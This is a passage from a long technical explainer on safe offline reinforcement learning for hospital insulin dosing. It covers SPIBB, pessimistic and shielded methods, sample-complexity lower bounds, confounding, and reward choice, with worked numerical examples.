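| Dose | Records | Baseline probability | Estimated return | SPIBB probability |
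|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 82% | 0.60 | 0% |
| Medium | 40 | 17% | 0.70 | 99% |
| High | 3 | 1% | 0.95 | 1% |

Q-learning would give every patient in this state the high dose because three patients did well on it. SPIBB leaves the high dose at 1% and moves the rest to the medium dose, which raises the estimated return in this state from 0.62 to 0.70. With a threshold of 50, SPIBB could not change the medium dose's probability either, so the policy would not change. With a threshold of 2, SPIBB would mistakenly give every patient the high dose, as Q-learning does.

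Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. If the three high-dose patients had done badly, the original algorithm would still give the high dose 1% of the time, while the variant would stop giving it. The variant did better in most of their experiments, but the safety proof doesn't cover it.

### How large the threshold has to be

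For the original algorithm, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

value of the new policy ≥ value of the baseline − ζ

where

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × ln(2SA × 2ˢ / δ)] − predicted gain

Here V is the largest absolute value a return can have, γ is the discount factor, S is the number of states (also the exponent of 2) and A is the number of actions. The predicted gain is the new policy's value minus the baseline's, both calculated in the model built from the data.

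The first term allows for errors in that model. A higher N shrinks it, because SPIBB can then change only actions that have more records. But a higher N also leaves fewer actions open to change, which reduces the predicted gain. If N is high enough, the new policy is identical to the baseline, so it can't be worse than it but offers no improvement.

The proof needs a far higher threshold N than anyone uses. The first test problem was a grid of 25 squares with four moves, a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.95. The baseline was worth 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. With δ = 0.05 and N = 10, the first term of ζ is about 181, so the theorem guarantees only that the new policy is no more than about 181 worse than the baseline, although all values lie between 0 and 1. Even if the model predicts a gain of 0.2, the largest possible, N has to be about 8.2 million before the theorem rules out a loss.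 The required N also grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

Laroche and colleagues mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20 in their experiments. The proof shows that the idea is sound in principle, but it cannot explain why such low thresholds were safe, so the evidence for their safety comes only from the experiments.

### Average and worst-case results

The researchers generated 100,000 datasets for each setting, trained a policy on every one and measured the policy's true value. They reported the average over all runs and the average over the worst 1%. The second average matters more to a hospital because it has only one dataset and can't know whether it is an unlucky one.

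On the grid, optimising the estimated model without restriction beat the baseline on average. But it fairly often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. The SPIBB variant outperformed the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. The original algorithm was slightly unsafe only with a low threshold and ten trajectories. The pass/fail test was nearly safe but performed well below the best policy.

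The proof assumes that the baseline collected the data. When a uniformly random policy collected them instead, SPIBB still did better than its competitors, but it was not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the dataset had at most 20 trajectories.

A second set of experiments used randomly generated problems with 50 states and baselines that ranged from poor to nearly optimal. With a poor baseline, unrestricted learning did best, both on average and in the worst runs, and SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce. With a nearly optimal baseline, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. "Safe" here allows for some loss, since the theorem permits a shortfall of ζ. The hospital's baseline is probably closer to the nearly optimal one, because experienced staff have refined it over years, and most changes to such a rule would make it worse.

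Laroche and colleagues also built a neural-network version of SPIBB for a simulated helicopter, whose positions and speeds are too varied to count. This version replaces each count with a *pseudo-count*, which adds up how similar the recorded states are to the current one. Ordinary deep Q-learning made the baseline worse on average and got the lowest possible score in its worst 10% of runs. SPIBB improved the average with any threshold of at least 1 and the worst 10% with thresholds of at least 8. The theorem doesn't cover pseudo-counts, and the distance used to compare helicopter positions has no obvious equivalent for patients.

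### When nobody has written the baseline down

The hospital has a written insulin rule, but its baseline policy also includes the nurses' departures from that rule, which no written rule describes. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates the baseline policy from the records. In the example, the estimated probability of the high dose is 3/243, or 1.2%.

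The guarantee then has to allow for a larger loss. The addition to ζ is

[2R / (1 − γ)] × √[(3SA + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2n]

where R is the largest size a single reward can have, n is the number of trajectories and δ′ is a further error rate, which raises the total from δ to δ + 2δ′. With 40,000 stays, 100 states, three doses, rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.025, this comes to about 4.3, on a scale from −20 to 20. Unlike the first term of ζ, it doesn't shrink when the user raises the threshold. As Simão and colleagues point out, if it did, someone could take an empty dataset, claim that an optimal policy had produced it and receive a guarantee of doing at least as well.

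They tested the method on the helicopter with 1,000 datasets of each size. They also tested Soft-SPIBB, which replaces the strict threshold with a limit on the total change in each state. Changing the probability of a rarely seen action counts more toward this limit. If uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times an action was seen, a change to the high dose in the example counts about eight times as much as the same change to the low dose.

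| Method | Beat the baseline, 3,000 steps of data | Beat the baseline, 10,000 steps | Score that 99% of runs exceeded, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 97.3% | 2.15 |
| Soft-SPIBB, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 99.6% | 2.47 |
| RaMDP (a penalty for rare actions) | 0.6% | 87.6% | 0.23 |
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 0.1% | 7.6% | −1.00 |

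The baseline policy scored 2.27 on average, and a neural network was used to estimate that policy. With 10,000 steps, not knowing the true baseline made little difference. With 3,000 steps, SPIBB with an estimated baseline failed to beat the true baseline in about two out of five runs, but it was still far more reliable than methods that ignore the baseline.

### Pessimism

When the data leave an action's value uncertain, SPIBB keeps to what the staff already do. Pessimistic methods instead lower the score of an action with few records, so the policy avoids it unless the evidence for it is strong.

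The best-known method of this kind is conservative Q-learning, from 2020. It adds a term to ordinary Q-learning that lowers the scores of actions the network currently rates highly and raises the scores of the recorded actions. In the dosing example, each record of a low or medium dose lowers the high dose's inflated score, and only the three records of a high dose raise it. The user sets the weight of this term. At zero the method is ordinary Q-learning, and at very high values it mostly imitates the records.

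Another starting point from the same year is *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020). Its algorithms estimate how frequently each combination of state and action occurs in the data. If the frequency is below a threshold b, the update counts the combination's future return as 0, the lowest possible value in their setting:

target = reward + γ × (highest score in the next state among actions that pass the filter, or 0 if none does)

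If the next state is the one in the dosing example, ordinary Q-learning passes back a value of 0.95. SPIBB passes back 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.95, or about 0.70, and the conservative update passes back exactly 0.70. The difference between SPIBB and the conservative update matters more in a state that occurs only once. If the nurse gave a high dose there, the estimated baseline gives it 100% of the time, so SPIBB passes back whatever return the model inferred from that one patient, while the conservative update passes back 0.

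Liu and colleagues show this failure in two very small problems where the behaviour policy is unknown. SPIBB and BCQ, the method that considers only actions similar to those in the data, found the best policy less often as the dataset grew, because rare and misleading events began to appear in it. Both methods recovered with much more data. BCQ failed because it checks how common an action is within a state but not how common the state is, so if a state occurs only once, the action recorded there accounts for 100% of that state's data.

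### Close to the best covered policy, but perhaps worse than the baseline

Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their policy-iteration algorithm returns a policy whose value is close to that of the best policy the data cover. A policy counts as covered if it rarely leads to combinations of state and action that fail the filter. The possible shortfall includes a sampling error of the order of

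(U/b) × V × √(ln(K/δ)/n) / (1 − γ)³

Here n is the number of recorded steps, and K is the number of value functions multiplied by the number of policies that the algorithm can choose from. U is an upper bound on the probability that any policy puts on a single state and action, and is at most 1 if the states can be listed. Further terms account for errors in the estimated frequencies, value functions the algorithm cannot represent, and the chance that the covered policy leaves the covered region.

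This theorem requires the data to cover only one good policy, whereas earlier theorems generally required coverage of every policy the algorithm might consider, including terrible ones. If one doctor in ten is excellent and treats enough patients, the algorithm can in principle learn to do about as well as that doctor, even though the ten doctors perform much worse on average.

But this does not guarantee that the new policy beats the baseline. Suppose the present rule is worth 0.80 because nurses use many specialised doses, each too rare to pass the filter, and the best policy using only common doses is worth 0.70. An algorithm that returns the 0.70 policy has met its guarantee, but the hospital would do worse by adopting it. A guarantee of improvement also requires the baseline's own actions to pass the filter. Liu and colleagues prove such a result for problems with finitely many states.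 Their result requires b to be no higher than the frequency of the rarest combination, which makes U/b very large.

The theorem also doesn't tell the hospital how good its new policy is. It bounds the gap between that policy's value and the value of the best covered policy, but the latter is unknown, and so are some of the terms in the bound. Putting in values doesn't help much. With γ = 0.95, b = 0.001, U = 1, ln(K/δ) = 20 and a million recorded steps, the expression above is about 36,000 times the largest possible return.

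### Settings that the old records do not determine

Someone has to choose the threshold b, which a practitioner who reads "provably good" may not notice. Liu and colleagues trained policies to balance a pole on a cart, using 10,000 recorded steps, and reported each method's result with the best threshold from a short list. For their own method, the candidates were frequencies of 0.005, 0.001 and 0.0001, which correspond to 50 records, 10 records and 1 record. The best threshold changed with the data, and was higher when the behaviour policy had varied its actions less. They could find it by running every policy in the simulator, but a hospital would have to choose a threshold before seeing any results.

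The results of RaMDP, the penalty method in the table above, can depend heavily on such a choice. RaMDP subtracts κ/√(number of records) from the reward for each action. On the grid, Laroche and colleagues found it very effective on average at κ = 0.003. At 0.002 or below it behaved like unrestricted learning. At 0.004 or above it could produce policies that stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of going to the goal. On the helicopter they tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 without success. Simão and colleagues later used κ = 1 there with 10,000 steps of data, and the method beat the baseline in most runs. With 3,000 steps they used κ = 1.75, and it almost never beat the baseline. Both values are more than 300 times the one that suited the grid. An analyst who had seen only the grid results might have judged the method excellent and used the wrong κ in the hospital.

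Some checks need no live trial. Liu and colleagues suggest calculating how often the learned policy's choice passes the filter in the recorded states, and lowering b if it rarely does. This can show that b is too strict, but not that it is too lax. The next part of the evidence addresses the empirical question of whether offline evaluation can be used to choose between settings.

A guarantee can also weaken when the algorithm doesn't compute exactly what was proved. *BRPO* (Sohn, Chow and colleagues, 2020) blends the behaviour policy with a new one, in proportions that can differ for every state and action. Sohn and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement, but it contains a penalty that depends on the worst starting state, which is impossible to compute when there are too many states to go through. Their algorithm uses the average over starting states instead, so the number it maximises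 may no longer be a lower bound. For example, if the penalty is 0.1 in 99 equally likely states and 5 in one, the maximum is 5 but the average is about 0.15. Sohn and colleagues say that this gap could be limited under further assumptions.

Pessimism about rare actions doesn't protect against errors that run through all the data. In the diabetes simulations of Frost and colleagues, conservative Q-learning trained on four-hour averages did worse than the simulated clinician because the averaging caused such errors. Liu and colleagues write more generally that no batch method yet combines low variability between runs, reliable stopping once it has found a good policy, and a sharp confidence interval for its performance.

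### A limit on reaching unsafe states

SPIBB's guarantee is relative to the baseline, so if the current policy often causes dangerously low blood sugar, the new one may too. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a *shield*, which filters out actions likely to lead to a state the user has marked as unsafe.

The user lists the unsafe states and the target states, and also has to know which transitions between states are possible, though not how likely they are. The method then puts an interval around each transition probability:

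estimate ± √(ln(2/δ′) / 2N)

N is now the number of times the action appears in that state, and δ′ is the total permitted error rate divided by the number of possible transitions. The method uses the least favourable probabilities within these intervals to calculate each action's risk of reaching an unsafe state before a target, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards. It removes every action whose risk is above a limit θ and divides the removed actions' baseline probability equally among the others. Then it runs SPIBB with the remaining actions.

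With 1,000 possible transitions and a total error rate of 0.1, the margins in the example are 0.16 for the low dose, 0.35 for the medium dose and more than 1 for the high dose. If 2% of patients on each of the first two doses had dangerous lows, the worst-case risks would be about 18% and 37%. With θ = 0.2, only the low dose would pass, and the shield would remove the medium dose that SPIBB preferred.

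The guarantee applies to each action separately and doesn't account for the risks a patient has already run. Suppose a dose carries a 10% risk of an unsafe state and the patient could be treated without risk afterwards. The dose is allowed because its total risk of 10% is below the limit of 20%. But if the policy gives such a dose at each of ten decisions, the chance of reaching an unsafe state is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The proof also assumes that every state has at least one action that passes. When none does, the program allows the actions closest to the limit.

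Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB and another batch method with and without the shield on four simulated problems, with 1,000 runs per setting. The shield generally improved both the average and the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce, and made little difference when data were plentiful. It helped most in a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, where the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, the shielded policies trained on little data stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal.

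The comparison isn't quite even, because the shielded methods know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The maze has so many transitions that a margin of 0.1 requires roughly 800 records of an action in a state, so with small datasets, much of the benefit there probably comes from this extra knowledge rather than from the estimated risks.

### An offline policy as a starting point

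All these methods treat the policy as finished when the hospital adopts it. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training should not aim for a finished policy if the policy will keep learning in use. Pessimism can reduce the probability of an unfamiliar action almost to zero, and later training may then never rediscover that action, even if it is the best one. They want offline training to produce a policy that takes account of what has happened since deployment, sometimes tries uncertain actions and corrects itself.

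One way to do this is to keep several models of the environment that all fit the old data, and to update their probabilities as new results come in. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the high dose is better than the usual one by 2 per patient and a 70% chance that it is worse by 1. Giving every patient the high dose would lose 0.1 per patient on average, so the best fixed policy is to keep the usual dose. But suppose there are 20 patients, and the first patient's result is enough to show which dose is better. Then a policy that tries the high dose on the first patient, and continues with it only if it is better, gains 0.3 × 2 × 20 − 0.7 × 1 = 11.3 on average over the usual dose.

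One patient would not be enough to reveal the truth, and the loss falls on a real person. Ni and colleagues accept that safety is a reason for conservatism in high-stakes settings, and that even adaptive policies may need some of it. They also acknowledge that overestimated values become a problem again once the restrictions are relaxed, and that a theory of guarantees for adaptive policies is largely missing. Their paper is a position paper, and the earlier work on adaptability that it cites mostly uses very simple problems or modified versions of existing ones. The argument is strongest where experiments are cheap, reversible and monitored, the same conditions under which a live test made sense.

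The original SPIBB algorithm has this advantage to a small degree. Under it, 1% of patients still receive the high dose, so the hospital keeps collecting evidence about that dose. Laroche and colleagues suggest that this may make the original algorithm preferable to their variant when a policy is retrained over several rounds.

### The guarantees side by side

The hospital could use SPIBB to find a candidate and then apply the pass/fail test to records it had held back. But SPIBB can change the policy sharply where it has enough records, which makes estimates based on importance weights unreliable. In the dosing example, the mean squared weight is 5.8 for one decision, about 190 for three and about 41 million for ten. SPIBB's own guarantee uses a model instead of these weights, which requires the recorded state to contain everything relevant to what happens next.

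| Method | Main assumptions | What the proof guarantees | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail test with the truncated bound | Independent trajectories, known action probabilities, a future like the past and a single test | A chance of at most δ of releasing a policy below the floor | The floor, δ and the lowest possible return |
| SPIBB | States that can be listed and contain everything relevant, and data collected by the baseline | With probability at least 1 − δ, a value no more than ζ below the baseline's | The baseline or an estimate of it, δ and the threshold N |
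| Conservative update of Liu and colleagues | Accurate frequency estimates and value functions the program can represent | With high probability, a value close to that of the best covered policy | The frequency estimates, the threshold b and the sets of value functions and policies to search |
| SPIBB with a shield | As for SPIBB, plus known possible transitions and a permitted action in every state | With high probability, every permitted action leaves a way to continue with risk no higher than θ | As for SPIBB, plus the unsafe and target states, θ and an error rate for the shield |

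## Theory: what no analysis of old data can guarantee

All the guarantees so far depend on assumptions. The hospital can check some of these in its records, but it has to justify others from outside knowledge, no matter how good the algorithm is.

### Why success elsewhere does not transfer by itself

The most general result of this kind is the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the early 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on the previous mornings. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories and 2⁷ = 128 possible prediction rules, because a rule needs a prediction for each of seven possible pasts. Every rule is right all three times in one history, right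 twice in three, right once in three and always wrong in one. If all eight histories count equally, every rule is right half the time on average.

The theorem extends this to yes-or-no predictions in general. Every learning algorithm has an average error of one half on cases outside the training data, when the average gives equal weight to every possible relationship between the cases and the answers. The theorem covers only these unseen cases, and it doesn't hold for every way of measuring error.

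Real problems are not spread evenly over all the possible ones, so it does not follow that all algorithms are equally good in practice. Weighting all possible problems equally turns the oatmeal example into a series of fair coin tosses, in which the past carries no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

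But the objection doesn't tell the hospital which algorithm to trust. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that an algorithm does well when it suits the problems that actually occur, and that knowing they are unevenly distributed doesn't reveal how. Predicting that the oatmeal will be the same as yesterday works well if good oatmeal tends to come in runs, but is wrong every day after the first if the cook alternates, and both worlds are far from uniform. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) also gives a worst-case version of the theorem, which says that for any learner that sees too few of the possible cases, some task exists on which it has a real chance of doing badly. This version uses the uniform average over problems only as a step in the proof.

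One response is to assume that simple, structured problems are more likely than chaotic ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some algorithms then do better than others on average, but the algorithms it finds that do well on all structured problems are computable only in the limit. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer an answer specific to each problem. Many standard methods take both data and a *model*, a set of hypotheses to choose from. Theory can show that such a method does well relative to whatever model it is given, and the user then has to justify the model for the problem at hand.

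So a method's success on Atari games supports using it for insulin dosing only as far as the two problems share the structure that made it work. The analyst may have good reasons to expect some shared structure, for instance that patients with similar readings need similar doses, but those reasons come from physiology, not from the Atari scores.

The pass/fail test is consistent with the theorem because it can always return "no solution found". Its limit δ holds for any kind of patient, provided future patients resemble the recorded ones, but how often the test finds a better policy depends on whether the search suits the problem.

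### When good coverage and a correct model are not enough

Suppose the analyst does have a suitable model, meaning that her program chooses from a set of value functions that contains the right one. Suppose also that her data have good coverage. In ordinary prediction, these two conditions are enough to learn from a moderate amount of data. Several theorems prove that they are not always enough in batch reinforcement learning. Researchers also call these theorems lower bounds, but they bound the amount of data that any method needs, not the value of a policy.

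Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the value function of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features and that the data cover these features as evenly as possible. They prove that estimating a policy's value with 90% confidence can still take on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples, where H is the number of decisions.

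The example has H levels, each with d/2 ordinary states and one special state. With d = 8, each level has four ordinary states. The special state's features are half the sum of the ordinary states' features, so if each ordinary state is worth v, the special state is worth 4v/2 = 2v. One of the two actions leads from any state to the special state one level down. An ordinary state is therefore worth as much as the special state one level down, so values double with each level up.

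The data contain only ordinary states, which give no reward until the last level, where the reward is +1 or −1 with equal or nearly equal probability. With 20 levels, the special state at the top is worth 1 if the average reward at the last level is about one millionth, and 0 if it is exactly zero. Telling these cases apart means distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.00005% of the time, which takes about a trillion tosses.

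Wang and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. The first is to keep the new policy close to the data. Their bound on the squared error includes a factor at each step for the mismatch between the policy and the data, and these factors multiply. Over 20 steps, factors of 1.1 multiply to 6.7, but factors of 2 multiply to about a million. The second is to require that updating any function in the program's set gives another function in the set, a condition called *completeness*. A larger neural network doesn't necessarily help, because adding even one function to the set can break completeness.

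Noise causes the trouble in that example, but even with perfect measurements, the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows this for a program that sees the exact reward and transition probabilities for every recorded state and action. The result holds even if someone who knows every possible version of the problem, but not which one is real, chooses in advance which states and actions to record.

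The construction can be illustrated with drugs. A doctor can choose a safe treatment worth 1/2 or a mixture of d drugs. The closer the mixture is to some ideal mixture, the more likely the patient is to stay in treatment. In half the versions of the problem, mixtures very close to the ideal also produce a benefit, and the best policy is worth 1. In the other half, no mixture produces a benefit. Nobody knows the ideal beforehand, so a dataset fixed in advance must contain an enormous number of mixtures to guarantee that one is close enough. Zanette's formula puts that number above 250 billion for 21 drugs and γ = 0.99.

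The analyst can work out the ideal mixture from how likely patients were to stay in treatment, but her data don't include that mixture. A learner that could run new trials would need only 22, one for each drug to find the ideal mixture and one to test it. This difficulty depends on treatment having no fixed end. With a fixed number of steps and perfect measurements, d records per step would be enough. But real hospital data are noisy, which brings back the problem that Wang and colleagues found.

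In both examples, the data lack part of what matters. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked whether full coverage would solve the problem in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a theory paper with the same main title as the tutorial. They required the data to include every state and action that any policy could reach, with none more than 16 times rarer than under any policy. Liu and colleagues note that doctors rarely or never make decisions with a poor prognosis, so hospital records fail this condition even when they cover good policies well. The program in the 2021 paper also has only two value functions to choose between, one of which is correct.

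Their example, again retold as medicine, compares an old treatment worth 3/8 with a new one. The new treatment puts the patient in one of a huge number of intermediate conditions, which lead to a good outcome worth 1 or a bad one worth 0. The data also include conditions that no treatment can produce, which lead to a bad outcome or to a third outcome whose reward nobody has recorded.

| | World A | World B |
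|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded conditions that the new treatment can produce | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a good outcome from those conditions | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third outcome from the other conditions | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Good, third and bad outcomes in the data | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 | 1/8, 3/8, 1/2 |
| Value of the new treatment | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Better choice | Old treatment | New treatment |

The outcomes have the same frequencies in both worlds, but the right decision is different. To tell the worlds apart, the analyst must know which conditions the new treatment produces. Some records show this, but each covers a single step rather than a whole stay, so she can't follow a patient from the treatment to the outcome. She can link the two only if the same condition appears in another record. With S possible conditions, this takes at least on the order of S^(1/3) records, and S has no limit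 when the state includes many continuous measurements. Extra data about irrelevant patients therefore do harm here, because the program can't distinguish them from relevant ones.

Hospitals keep records of whole stays, which would settle this case. But another paper titled *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) shows that whole trajectories don't solve the problem of estimating a policy's value in general. It constructs cases in which the data are complete trajectories from one behaviour policy, coverage is reasonable and the set of value functions contains the true one, yet the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. When hardly any state appears twice, the best a program can do is group states that its value functions can't distinguish. The recorded states in a group may behave quite differently from the ones that the new policy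 would reach.

Stronger assumptions help. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) proves that whole trajectories and good coverage are enough when every policy's value function is a weighted sum of known features. But *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that completeness and a correct set of only four functions may not be enough when the data cover only the best policy, even with whole trajectories. Liu and colleagues' guarantee for pessimistic learning also needs good coverage of only one policy, but it assumes completeness for every policy the program may consider.

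These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that insulin dosing resembles them. They rule out a general proof from coverage and a correct model alone, so an analyst who claims a guarantee has to name a further assumption. For example, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that full coverage, as they define it, and a correct model are sufficient if each action always has the same result in the same state. This is another reason for caution about success in simulators, many of which are deterministic, unlike patients.

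### When the records omit the reason for treatment

The theorems above concern how much data a method needs. With *confounding*, no amount is enough. Suppose that doctors give a drug mainly to severely ill patients:

| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mild patients | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| 1,000 severe patients | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
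| All patients | 1,000 | 635 (63.5%) | 1,000 | 860 (86%) |

The drug helps both groups. If every patient got it, 77.5% would survive, and if nobody did, 70% would. But if the records omit severity, the analyst sees only the bottom row, in which the drug appears to lower survival by 22.5 percentage points.

Suppose she evaluates the policy of never giving the drug. She estimates that 86% of patients would survive, with a 95% lower bound of about 84%. Survival under the doctors was 74.75%, so the policy passes the test easily. But its true survival rate is 70%, so 95 more patients in every 2,000 would die if the hospital adopted it. With a hundred times as many records, the bound would rise to 85.8%, even further above the true rate. The calculation correctly bounds survival among patients like those the doctors chose not to treat, but the hospital needs to know how many patients would survive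 if nobody got the drug.

Nothing in the records would expose the mistake. In another hospital, severity might have no effect, doctors might decide who gets the drug by tossing a coin, and the drug might really reduce survival from 86% to 63.5%. Both hospitals would have the same data, but stopping the drug would increase deaths in the first and reduce them in the second.

*Sensitivity analysis* is a partial answer. The analyst asks how strong an unrecorded influence on treatment would have to be to overturn her conclusion. One common version limits how far any patient's true odds of treatment can differ from the odds in the records. Here the recorded odds are 1 to 1. If an untreated patient's true odds could differ by up to a factor of 2, the chance of going untreated was between 1/3 and 2/3, so the patient's weight should be between 1.5 and 3. The weights must average 2, because the 1,000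 untreated patients represent all 2,000. In the worst case, each of the 140 who died has a weight of 3, so they represent 420 deaths and survival is 79%.

| Largest factor allowed | Possible survival if nobody gets the drug |
|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 86% |
| 2 | 79% to 89.5% |
| 3 | 72% to 90.7% |
| 9 | 47.8% to 92.2% |

These ranges leave out sampling error. The lowest figure drops below the doctors' 74.75% once the factor reaches about 2.6. The analyst can ask the doctors whether something missing from the files could change the odds of treatment that much. In this example they would say yes, because severity changed the odds by a factor of 9. The method makes the assumption explicit and open to argument, but the factor can't be estimated from the data.

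It also becomes much less useful over a long stay. With even odds of treatment, a factor of 1.2 can raise the correct weight for one decision by at most 10%, but over 30 decisions the error could reach a factor of 1.1³⁰, or about 17. It is better to record what the doctors respond to or to randomise some treatments. The problem is serious in studies of sepsis records, because the sickest patients tend to get the most treatment.

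### When next year's patients are different

Even complete records describe only the past. Suppose a dosing rule scores 0.90 for mild patients and 0.50 for severe ones, and 80% of the recorded patients were mild. The rule's value is then 0.82, and the analyst might correctly compute a lower bound of 0.80. If a nearby hospital closes and half of next year's patients are severe, the value drops to 0.70, below that bound.

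If the records include severity, she can recalculate the value for the new mix. She can't do this if the response to treatment changes. For example, the hospital might switch to a feeding formula that raises blood sugar faster, and the old data don't include any patients who received it.

Splitting the records at random hides past changes, because every year then appears in both the training and test sets. Training on the earlier years and testing on the latest one is a better check, and a poor result would be a useful warning, but the smaller test set widens the margin of error. A good result shows only that the policy would have coped with changes that have already happened. The assumption that the future will resemble the past has to rest on knowledge of the ward and of what the hospital plans to change.

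### When the reward leaves out what matters

Changing the penalty of 20 for a dangerously low reading can reverse the choice between two policies, and even someone who knew exactly how both policies perform couldn't tell from that which penalty is right. Suppose policy A has 95% of readings in range and 1% dangerously low, so it averages 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Policy B has 75% in range and 0.2% dangerously low, so it averages 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71, and the hospital would choose A. With a penalty of 200, A would average −1.05 and B would average 0.35, so the hospital would choose B.

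The reward also affects how much the hospital can learn from its data, because it determines which policy looks best and therefore how far that policy departs from past practice. In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) look for rewards that permit a confident evaluation. They write the reward as a weighted sum of features. The resulting policy's estimated value must be within a chosen range of the clinicians' value, and the lower bound on the policy's value must not be too far below the estimate. If a designer's reward fails either condition, their algorithm looks for the closest reward that meets both.

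They applied this to deciding when to take patients off a ventilator, using data from 6,883 intensive-care admissions. The reward penalized more than 48 hours on the ventilator, having to put a patient back on it, and abnormal vital signs while off it. They computed effective sample sizes from stretches of about 20 hourly decisions in the test data.

| Original reward | Effective sample size | After adjustment |
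|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation only | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Return to the ventilator only | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Abnormal vital signs only | 113.1 | 119.1 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 |

The test set had 3,883 admissions, but the evaluation of the policy trained only to shorten ventilation rested on the equivalent of two patients. A hospital with this goal could hardly evaluate such a policy from its own records. The adjusted reward kept most of the weight on long ventilation and added small penalties for the other two outcomes.

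A reward that is easy to evaluate may still be the wrong one. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians tend to keep patients on ventilators too long, and their conditions favour rewards that agree with this habit. Their algorithm can also produce odd weights. When it started from the penalty for abnormal vital signs alone, it gave the penalty for returning to the ventilator a weight of −0.06, which, taken literally, slightly rewards taking a patient off too early. Random variation in their search may explain this, but someone has to read the weights to notice it.

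They do suggest checking whether a reward leads to a policy very unlike what experienced clinicians do, since that more likely means the designer forgot a constraint than discovered a better treatment. The hospital can make this comparison using its records before any trial, although agreement with the clinicians wouldn't prove that the reward is right.

### What the hospital can and can't check

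| Assumption | What fails if it is false | Can the data reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The new problem shares the structure that made the method work elsewhere | Earlier success is no reason to expect a good policy | Partly: a poor test result is a warning |
| The records cover what the new policy would do | Estimates rest on a few patients or on guesses | Largely, for one given policy: counts and a low effective sample size expose gaps |
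| The analyst knows how likely each recorded action was | Importance weights are wrong, and the errors multiply over a stay | Partly: she can compare predicted and actual treatment rates |
| The records include everything that affected both treatment and outcome | Even a tight bound can be far above the true value | No: sensitivity analysis shows only how much confounding would matter |
| The state includes everything relevant to what happens next | Learned models, marginalised estimators and SPIBB can mislead | Partly: she can test whether earlier history improves predictions |
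| The set of value functions is correct and complete | Errors can grow at every step | Partly: a poor fit is visible, but a good fit proves little about unrecorded states |
| Treatments and readings have the right times | Causes and effects can change places | Yes, if the original times survive and are accurate |
| Trajectories are independent | Margins are too narrow, for example after an outbreak | Partly: she can look for clusters by date, ward or staff |
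| The test data played no part in choosing the policy | The error rate can far exceed δ | No: this takes a log of every analysis |
| Future patients and care resemble the past | A bound that was correct for the old ward may not hold in the new one | Past changes, yes; future changes, no |
| The reward measures what matters | A policy can pass every test and still harm patients | No: strange recommendations are only a warning |

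## Experiments on how accurate offline evaluation is

If a hospital rejects a policy because its estimated value is too low, it never finds out whether the estimate was right. Researchers therefore test evaluation methods on problems where they know the policy's true value. They give each method old records and a new policy, then compare the method's estimate with the true value.

Offline evaluation methods are used to estimate a policy's value, put an interval around that value, and pick the best of several policies. A method can be good at one of these and bad at another. Suppose two policies have true values of 0.50 and 0.52. A method that estimates 0.70 and 0.72 is far off on both but picks the better policy, while a method that estimates 0.51 and 0.50 is close on both but picks the worse one. Similarly, if all values lie between 0 and 1, an interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true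 value but doesn't help in choosing a policy.

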